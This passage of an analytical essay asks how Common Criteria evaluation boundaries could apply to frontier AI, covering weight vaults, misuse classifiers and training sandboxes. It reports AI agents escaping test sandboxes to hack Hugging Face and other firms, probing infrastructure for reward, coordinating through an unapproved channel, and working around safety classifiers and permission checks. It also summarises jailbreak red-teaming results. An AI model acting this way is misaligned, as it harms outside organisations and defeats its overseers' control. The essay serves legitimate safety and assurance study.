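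For the second stack, Apple keeps a record of every Google machine in the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who obtained one manufacturer's signing key would still need the other's. But Apple wrote that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period. EY's opinion doesn't cover Google's data centres because the year it examined ended on 30 April, before the announcement.

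Apple at least keeps control of the software in both places. When a cloud company runs the serving stack for another developer's model, that developer may not be able to give a laboratory the evidence it needs. Patel gives the small example of encryption keys, which depend on random numbers. A program on a rented virtual machine receives these numbers through layers that the tenant can't inspect, so an evaluator who asks where the randomness physically comes from may get no answer.

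NIAP's profile has guidelines on when test results from one platform can be used for another, and Huawei's evaluators made a similar argument for MindSpore. That argument would be harder to accept for a frontier AI system's serving stack. A model may well give similar answers on two kinds of accelerator, but whether an administrator can read the accelerator's memory depends on the hardware and on the company that operates it.

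### Scoring two versions of the boundary

The result depends on which serving stack the developer certifies. In the table's software-only version, the developer claims conformance to NIAP's application profile and lists the weights as sensitive data. The private-inference version includes the machines and treats the goals of Google's design as if they had been written as a security target.

| Test threat | Serving software under NIAP's profile | Whole stack with a private-inference design |
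|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an outsider | Partly claimed, for network attacks and stored files; the platform is assumed trustworthy | Unmentioned: the protected asset is user data |
| Copying by an insider | Assumed: administrators are not hostile | Unmentioned for weights, though claimed for user data |
| Copying of capabilities through normal access | Assumed: users follow the security policy | Unmentioned: a quota limits requests but has another purpose |
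| Harmful use by a customer | Assumed: users are not hostile | Unmentioned: the goals concern the user's own data |
| Unauthorised action by the model itself | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

The larger boundary includes far more of the system and a much stronger defence against administrators. It still scores worse because the developer has claimed that defence for a different asset.

This would be fairly easy to change. A developer could list the weights as an asset and have the vault release their decryption key only to a machine with a valid attestation report, as Keystore does for Google's gateway. The mock vault's security depended on the assumption that servers receiving the decrypted weights would keep them secret, and an evaluator could now test much of that assumption. The developer's security claims would largely cover theft by an outsider and partly cover copying by an insider. An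 employee who can approve new software could still approve a version that writes the weights to a disk, so the developer would need to require several approvals and list that control too.

Nothing similar is available for the two threats that come from customers. The gateway can check who is asking and how often, but a paying customer's harmful request can't be identified without examining its content. In Google's system, the filter at the end of the route checks the answers, and NCC Group's consultants reported no test of how well it recognises harmful ones.

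## The misuse classifiers as the target

A developer concerned mainly with harmful use could make a misuse classifier, such as Google's filter, the target of evaluation. The security target would then have to make claims about what customers can get out of the model as well as who can access it.

### What goes inside the boundary

The target would need at least four parts. A screening model reads each conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. A written policy defines what counts as harmful, and developers can use it to generate training examples for the screening model. The last part is the code that acts on the verdict.

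The code that handles flagged requests is easy to overlook, but it determines what the customer experiences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps goes automatically to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. Programmers who connect their own software get no automatic fallback by default. Anthropic also uses a screening method called self-assessment, in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation after answering. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this method only flags conversations for investigation and blocks nothing.

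The boundary around the screening model is also hard to draw. Anthropic's current systems start with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally. Developers train a probe on one particular model, and the probe has no input without that model. A developer that leaves the guarded model outside the boundary has to assume that the serving stack passes on the right numbers from the right model. If the guarded model is inside, every update to its weights changes the target.

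### One name, several products

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 200 of them seek help with a weapon. With the threshold at 0.9, the classifier stops 120 of the 200, along with 300 harmless conversations. An engineer lowers the threshold to 0.6, and the classifier now stops 180 of the 200, along with 5,000 harmless ones. Customers would notice the difference, but the hash of the classifier's model file and the product's name are unchanged.

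Changing the policy has a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, because attackers do this more often than defenders. In this case, the version number did change along with the policy.

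Fable 5 changed at least twice within about a month but kept its name. At launch, Anthropic planned to quietly degrade answers to people who seemed to be building competing frontier models. After the outcry described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8. The change to the system card is dated 11 June, two days after release. The same article reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on 10 June but got a normal answer by the time of publication. Fable 5 returned to the market at the start of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the claim that this classifier blocks the technique that prompted American export controls "in over 99% of cases".

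A certificate for "Fable 5" would therefore have to identify the threshold, the policy and the action code as precisely as the software version. These are easy to specify, but the first version of the settings lasted two days, and an evaluation takes months. Freezing the settings for that long would also have left customers with a filter that blocked questions about protein.

### Constitutional Classifiers

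The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution", a policy listing harmful and permitted kinds of content, and used it to generate artificial conversations for training two classifiers. One screened what users typed, and the other screened the model's answer as it appeared. The aim was to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer in spite of its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful questions in a field, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

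Testers attacked the 2025 system for thousands of hours. It added 23% to the computing needed and wrongly refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor. The successor's classifier reads the answer together with the request. A probe checks everything, and in a month of real traffic it passed about 5.5% on to a larger classifier. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the larger classifier.

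Their testers had to find a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another language model graded each answer against a list of points, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The researchers tested four systems in this way:

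| System | Computing cost, 2025-style system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities and attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 style) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
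| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computing. If the 2025-style system still added 23% to computing, the newest one would add less than 1%. A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is even lower.

The security result is promising but rests on few events. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a strategy that answered all eight questions in the required detail. At the 2025-style system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, but if the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The four systems also guarded different models,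 and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty between tests. The newest system is probably the strongest of the four, but the table doesn't prove it because of these differences and the small number of vulnerabilities.

The researchers also measured the attack success rate on a fixed set of recorded attacks, about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had not used for training. The rate was roughly 1.4% against the probe alone and lower when they combined the probe with a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their method may understate such figures.

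Anthropic designed these tests and chose the questions, but government institutes in Britain and the United States, and the research organisation FAR.AI, also attacked versions of the system. Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes Anthropic's statement that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

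### What a requirement could assert

None of these results is a Common Criteria requirement, and it isn't obvious how to turn them into one. Patel objects to requirements for learned components because nobody can list the components' behaviour in advance. This objection is stronger for misuse classifiers than for Huawei's image models, because some users try to get past the classifiers.

The natural reply is that a developer can claim a rate. Cunningham and colleagues already do something close to this when they set thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Huawei's accuracy marks for hardened image models are a precedent from a real certificate. A developer could write:

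> **Requirement:** At threshold T, the classifier shall block at most 0.1% of the conversations in test set A and at least 95% of those in test set B.

Here set A would contain ordinary conversations, and set B would contain recorded attacks. An evaluator could check both numbers quickly, and two laboratories with the same files should get nearly the same result.

For false refusals, this works quite well. Ordinary users don't adapt their questions to trigger the filter, so a large sample of past conversations is a fair but imperfect guide to future ones. Cunningham and colleagues set both the 2025-style system and the single-classifier system to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but on real traffic one refused about twice as often as the other. The developer could also train the classifier on set A once it was public, so the laboratory would need to keep some conversations private.

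A claim about blocking is much weaker, because attackers adapt. Set B consists of known attacks, so a developer that fixes each one will eventually score 100%. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's cyber test set, but Anthropic says it does not expect them to be perfectly robust. If every new version gets a perfect score, the test can't show whether the latest is better or worse than the one before.

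Conversations are also harder to label than the photographs in MindSpore's tests. Someone has to judge whether a conversation is harmful, and with millions of conversations, another model usually does it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5's self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the conversations counted as harmful were those a stronger classifier had flagged, so the 78% measures how often one model agrees with another, and misuse that both miss doesn't affect it. Self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

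A block rate also doesn't show when the block came. On one benchmark of attacks on browser software, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns in runs that could last 300. That would meet a requirement that only counted flagged attempts, but a buyer would also want to know how far the model had got before being flagged.

The evaluator must also establish which safeguard stopped the request. Patel points out that a device passes a test of refusal only if it refuses for the right reason, and that the reason is often hard to see from outside. A frontier model frequently declines harmful requests without help from a classifier, so if an evaluator asks for nerve-agent instructions and gets a refusal, the classifier may have done nothing. To find out, she would need the classifier's verdicts or a version of the model trained without refusals, and only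 the developer could supply either.

A developer could deal with most of this by splitting the claim. Rates for false refusals and known attacks, measured on fixed sets, can serve as functional requirements. The search for new attacks belongs under the assurance requirements, as part of the vulnerability analysis. The time taken to find a vulnerability, such as the 30 hours in one case, goes into an attack-potential score.

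That would take a lot of work, though, and the result would depend heavily on who did it. The 1,736 hours come to about 43 working weeks for one person, while SGS Brightsight spent six weeks testing MindSpore. The bounty testers found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's from the system that runs a small classifier and then a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A certificate based on the bounty would have accurately reported its results but underestimated what those experts could do.

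### Traffic that never meets the classifier

Even a perfect classifier protects only the conversations that pass through it, and Anthropic offers the same model without some of its safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has classifiers that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations, with separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code vulnerability scanner available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

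Mythos 5.1 relies on customer vetting instead of Fable 5.1's misuse classifiers. Someone who defends a power grid needs to know how an attacker would break in, and a filter strict enough for the public would get in the way. But a certificate for Fable 5.1's classifiers would give no assurance about Mythos 5.1, and a buyer couldn't use a hash of the weights to tell which of the two they had. In a security target for Mythos 5.1, the honesty of vetted customers would be an assumption.

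The fallback model is also outside the target, because when Fable 5 hands over a request, Opus 4.8 writes the answer. On the same browser benchmark, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 out of 16 markers of progress towards a working attack, and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. Anthropic therefore makes a relative claim, that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. An evaluator could test that the handover happens, but a separate certificate would have to cover how much harm Opus 4.8 could do.

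The instructions that a product gives its model also matter. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests with the production classifiers switched off. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API with no instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. Companies that build on the API write their own instructions, so their customers may get a different level of protection from the same model, however much the classifier adds.

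Some conversations bypass the classifier because the developer has switched it off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon classifiers. A laboratory could have certified those classifiers during that period and found nothing wrong, because the fault was in where Anthropic applied them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers staff use separately, under internal monitoring and blocking measures that include classifiers for internal deployments.

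Other misuse does reach the classifier, but split into pieces too small to recognise. Some business customers have an agreement that Anthropic will not keep their conversations, which makes it harder to connect one request with another. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a separate service for these customers, in public beta since November, that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. A certificate for the classifier would cover that service only if the developer had put it inside the boundary.

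People who run stolen or open weights can leave the classifier out, and so can companies that distil a model. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), other developers have released distilled models without comparable safeguards.

### How the classifier target scores

A developer would probably cover all these routes with one sentence in its security target stating that every request to the model passes through the classifier. The standard allows this as an assumption about the operational environment. If the developer also offers Mythos 5.1, the assumption would be false unless it were limited to the Fable 5.1 service, and a careful evaluator might insist on that limit. The table uses the narrower wording and assumes the developer claims rates on fixed test sets for the topics Fable 5's classifiers cover.

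| Test threat | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an outsider | Assumed | The classifier works only if nobody runs the model elsewhere |
| Copying by an insider | Assumed | The same assumption covers a copy that an employee takes |
| Copying of capabilities through normal access | Partly claimed, partly unmentioned | The classifier looks for distillation attempts, but no requirement covers harvesting that looks like ordinary use |
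| Harmful use by a customer | Partly claimed, partly unmentioned | Rates apply to the listed topics and known attacks, and fraud, for example, may not be on the list |
| Unauthorised action by the model itself | Unmentioned | The classifier judges what customers ask for, and the model isn't listed as a threat agent |

A boundary around the misuse classifiers is the first that lets a developer claim anything about harmful use. It also addresses distillation better than a boundary around the vault or the serving stack. Anthropic says its newer defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, but it calls the evidence early and has not shown how much of the reduction comes from the classifiers.

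The theft rows describe a developer that states its assumption about stolen copies. No rule requires this, and a developer that left the assumption out would mention neither threat.

A developer might try to improve the last row by adding the model's own misbehaviour to the policy, since a classifier can check a model's planned actions as easily as a customer's requests. But the model might then have a reason to get around the classifier. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

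## The training cluster and test environments as the target

Developers often train and test new models with the misuse classifiers switched off, so a certificate for the classifiers would not apply to that work. A developer could instead draw the boundary around the training cluster and test environments.

### What a training boundary would hold

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. One attempt at a programming task could go like this:

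1. The job scheduler, the program that shares out the cluster's machines, reserves accelerators and starts a copy of the model.
2. The data pipeline supplies a task, such as a program with a bug to fix.
3. The model works on the task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and tools.
4. A grader, which may be another model, scores the result.
5. The training software updates the weights and, at intervals, saves a checkpoint to storage.

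Developers also test unreleased models in sandboxes without changing the weights. A boundary around the training system would include the accelerators, scheduler, data pipeline, graders, sandboxes and checkpoint storage, where each file is another copy of the weights. It would also include the researchers' accounts, since someone who can start a run may be able to choose its tasks and read its checkpoints.

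Even listing everything in the training cluster and test environments is difficult. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI shut down a family of research models. Staff reported that all work with them had stopped by 23 July, but later found one more checkpoint in use, which they shut down on 29 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report on that incident, each training or test run had its own sandbox, a container with a command line and a browser. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, and the rules varied by task. Some runs were supposed to have no Internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a cache. The containers installed software through an internal package service, which OpenAI ran with software from the company JFrog.

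If a developer certified only the containers, the evaluation would not cover the cache and package service that many of them shared. Each container's isolation would then depend on an assumption about both services, much as the login product depended on the customer's directory.

### Why product evaluation treats this as process

Common Criteria evaluators examine a developer's workplace as evidence about the product. From EAL3 upward, the developer has to document the physical, technical and staffing controls that keep the design and code confidential and intact, and the evaluator confirms that the developer applies them. MindSpore's EAL2 evaluation did not have to include these steps.

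The arrangement makes sense for a firewall. Customers never receive the developer's build servers and only need to know that nobody stole or altered the product there. An unfinished firewall also does nothing by itself, whereas a partly trained model with tools can act. The usual controls were designed to prevent theft and sabotage of the product, not to protect outsiders from it.

A developer could still make the training environment the target of evaluation, since a target does not have to be a product. It is less clear who would use the certificate. Customers buy answers from the finished model, and the companies that a failed test would harm most may never have dealt with the developer.

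Process and product are also hard to separate here, because the training environment shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind a research model and found that the model probed infrastructure beyond its task more often as the run went on, and that this sometimes earned it a reward. Inspecting the site's locks and access lists would not have revealed this behavior.

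### Which systems the July incident crossed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools. They got out to the Internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the models also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure.

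The table sorts the systems that the agents crossed by who ran them.

| System | Who ran it | Inside a training boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes where the agents worked | OpenAI | Yes |
| The package service that the sandboxes shared | OpenAI, with JFrog's software | Only if the developer includes supporting services |
| Machines and a cloud cluster behind the research environment | OpenAI, partly on a public cloud | Only in the widest version |
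| An account on a storage platform | A user of a company that OpenAI does not name | No |
| A security-testing application | A customer of the cloud company Modal | No |
| 41 production workers (programs that process datasets) and four private code repositories | Hugging Face | No |

The first three rows are the systems that should have contained the agents, and the last three are systems that belonged to other people. A developer could not include other people's servers in its own target of evaluation, but it could name them in the security target as assets that the target of evaluation has to protect. The evaluation laboratory would then have to test the containment.

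None of the boundaries in the earlier sections would have included the systems that failed. A vault, a serving stack and a set of misuse classifiers could all have been accurately certified on the day of the break-in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had run the tests without its classifiers, its standing instructions for released models, or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions.

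OpenAI later tried those safeguards on the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt OpenAI replayed. The company made these measurements itself, after it knew what to look for. They are still fair evidence that the safeguards help where OpenAI uses them, which makes it more important for a certificate to state where the developer switches them off.

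According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. An evaluator who examined one sandbox at a time would have seen too little. The right target was all the sandboxes and the services they shared.

### The investigation had a boundary too

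OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

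OpenAI's own timeline is much longer, beginning on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package service. It includes forbidden Internet access in May, a compromise of the package service that staff found on 5 July, and separate activity against OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. The company under review had therefore set a time boundary that excluded the early warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of those warnings could have triggered an earlier response.

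In OpenAI's favour, it published the longer timeline on the same day as the outside report. The investigators also state that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since argued for broader access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigator needs, including the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data.

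An evaluated configuration can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents had reached the Internet again by 8 July. A laboratory's findings on the June version would have described a system that no longer existed. OpenAI drew a similar lesson: "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once."

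### When the test environment belongs to a contractor

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the Internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. OpenAI ran its own sandboxes, but these models had been working in, or interacting with, a test environment that belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that designs and helps run such tests.

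Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without Internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was in fact connected, and neither company knew until the review. In a security target for Anthropic's training cluster, the same belief would have been a routine line:

> **Assumption:** The contractor's test environment has no connection to the Internet.

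An evaluator would probably have accepted it without checking whether it was true, because it is realistic for this kind of test.

Anthropic says these tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This separation was sensible and presumably reduced the damage to Anthropic. But a laboratory that certified those internal systems would have found no problem with them while the models were entering other companies' systems through Irregular's environment.

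A developer could try to bring the contractor's environment inside the boundary. But the contractor might refuse to give the laboratory access, especially if it also works for the developer's competitors. The environment would then stay outside the boundary as an assumption.

Alternatively, the contractor could get its own certificate, which every developer it works for could use. This would be cheaper overall, but it might not have prevented Anthropic's incidents. If the contractor's certificate covered an environment whose Internet connection is a setting, and the developer's security target assumed the connection was off, each target could pass its own evaluation and the misunderstanding over the setting would remain. Somebody would still have to test the two together, with the settings used in practice.

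Anthropic has chosen to treat the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promises more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. In Common Criteria terms, it would start checking something it had assumed. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Irregular's public response that the risks require "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

The incidents also bear on whether a developer can rely on the model to stop by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real Internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases, but they are enough to show why the standard's ban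 on assumptions about the target is useful here. Under that ban, a developer that put the model inside the boundary could not simply assume that it would stop.

### A boundary around a training run

Before July, OpenAI's written rules applied more to release than to training. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches Critical, the highest capability threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally". A research model that stayed in-house and below the Critical threshold could fall largely outside both frameworks.

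OpenAI tightened its practice in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring takes an estimated 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

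OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That definition concerns deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

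The proposal draws a boundary around a run instead of a product. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up the training tasks, penalise models that cheat on them, and track whether models notice that someone is testing them.
- **Containment.** They should attack their own sandboxes, and every service the model could touch, to find gaps before the model does.
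- **Monitoring.** They should watch agents live, pause a run automatically if it triggers a serious alert, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterward.

Reviewing a safety case suits a training run better than certifying it does. A Common Criteria evaluation takes months, and by the time it ends the developer may have finished the run and started the next. The reviewer of a safety case can also object that a danger is missing, because the developer has to argue that the run as a whole is safe enough. A Common Criteria evaluator has to take the developer's list of threats largely as given.

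This review is much less independent than a laboratory evaluation, however. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and each of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Everyone with these powers works for the developer, whereas a laboratory that the developer picks and pays is at least a separate company, and a national scheme checks its work.

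The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. Read strictly, they would have covered some of OpenAI's early warnings in May, which occurred in training runs, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, which occurred during tests. Training and testing shared the same infrastructure, so a good safety case for training would probably have improved testing too.

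A model from one training run may also write training data for other models or grade their answers, so a fault in it can spread. OpenAI proposes that developers should be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model. It had to do something similar in July, when it stopped work on both its research model and the models derived from it.

Containment is hard to evaluate because a testing laboratory tests a target against an attacker of a stated ability, and in a sandbox the attacker is the model itself. Developers can't state the model's ability in advance because they run the tests to find out what it can do. OpenAI suggests using checkpoints from frontier training runs as the attackers. This is probably the best substitute available, but a later checkpoint may be stronger than the one used in the tests.

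### What has changed since October 2026

OpenAI has put much of this into practice. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) describes how OpenAI rebuilt the environment and used its strongest models to attack it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now believes frontier training should take place without live Internet access. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Training and testing both belong to the research stage, so the gap between them has narrowed, at least in the written policy.

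On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess models during training and internal use, as a complement to its safety cases. Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. The claims it will test include that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. An evaluation laboratory would recognise these as claims about a target, which most public safety statements do not make.

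The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

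OpenAI then suggested a different trigger for these checks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI wants all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. OpenAI also doesn't say who would enforce the rule.

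### How the training boundary scores

The table assumes that a developer includes the sandboxes and shared services in the target, excludes contractors' environments, and lists both its own checkpoints and other people's systems as assets.

| Test threat | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an outsider | Partly claimed, partly assumed | A laboratory can test the protection of checkpoints in the cluster, but copies on the serving stack or with contractors are outside |
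| Copying by an insider | Partly claimed, partly assumed | Limits on researchers' accounts are testable, while the security target assumes that administrators are honest |
| Copying of capabilities through normal access | Unmentioned | Customers never use the training cluster |
| Harmful use by a customer | Unmentioned | The same reason applies |
| Unauthorised action by the model itself | Partly claimed, partly assumed | The developer claims that its own sandboxes hold the model and assumes that contractors' sandboxes do |

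This is the first boundary under which a developer makes claims about the model's own actions. Those claims apply only until release, when the model starts to work with customers' tools and data outside the training cluster.

What the evaluation covers also depends on which assets the developer chooses. If the security target named only the checkpoints, a model that broke into another company without touching the checkpoints would not have violated any requirement. OpenAI's safety cases are better in this respect, since the published guidelines deal mainly with what the model might do. But a threat that a safety case addresses would not count as claimed without a laboratory's tests.

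## The whole developer organisation as the target

Several of the 2026 failures, such as Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular, arose in gaps between boundaries. A developer could try to address such gaps by drawing the boundary around the whole company, including its staff, offices, research clusters and public services.

Common Criteria offers no certificate for a company. In the foreword to the MindSpore report, Brown and colleagues list what the Dutch scheme certifies: IT products, protection profiles and sites. Of these, a site is the closest to a company.

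### What a site certificate covers

A site is one or more places where people design, build, test or ship products. Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007), led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, introduced site certificates to save money. A chip company may design in one country, test in another and manufacture in a third. Without reusable results, the evaluators of each new product would have to visit the same sites again.

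The developer decides what counts as a site. A site can be a whole development environment or part of one location, and it can span several locations and departments. The site security target defines the physical boundary as a list of addresses and the logical boundary as the part the site plays in making products. A developer could therefore include much of its research operation in a site.

The checks are narrower because a site security target may not contain functional requirements, and its assurance requirements may come only from the class that deals with a product's life cycle. Every certified site must track the versions of the files it handles, control changes to them, and protect the confidentiality and integrity of the design. The guidance's examples of threats include a hacker who copies design files over the network, an employee who alters source code and a cleaner who steals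 confidential information.

These examples apply quite well to the theft of weights. A researcher who walks out with a checkpoint is like the cleaner who steals, and a site evaluator would examine the controls meant to stop both. The mock vault's security target, by contrast, assumed that approved staff were trustworthy.

The guidance doesn't fit a model that breaks out of its sandbox, because it counts something as an asset only if damage to it would probably harm the product made at the site. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a separate company. A site evaluator might have objected to the first intrusion, but the guidance gives her no reason to treat Hugging Face's servers as something the site has to protect.

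Sii's *Site Security Target Lite* (2023) covers only the Gdańsk branch of Sii, a Polish company, at a single address, and it runs to 71 pages. An AI developer with research offices in several cities and rented space in many data centres would need either a much longer document or many separate ones. If it certified the sites separately, somebody would also have to check them in combination, because the guidance says that combining certified sites doesn't necessarily give the same assurance as each site alone.

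The certification body TrustCB now runs a site certification scheme based on the Dutch one. It accepts software development sites, test facilities and data centres if they help make chips, operating systems or applications intended for a security evaluation. A frontier developer would therefore need a product headed for evaluation before its laboratories could qualify. Under EUCC, the EU's version of Common Criteria, manufacturers can still rely on a single site audit, according to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*. The minimum site requirements from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, focus on the security of the development environment and don't cover the other life-cycle checks.

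### The certificates that AI developers hold

The certificates and audit reports that AI developers hold cover management systems and services. A management system is an organisation's documented way of finding risks, choosing controls, assigning responsibility and correcting failures. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for information security management systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI. The organisation chooses the scope of its system, and under ISO/IEC 27001 it lists its chosen controls in a Statement of Applicability. Auditors then check whether the organisation follows its own system.

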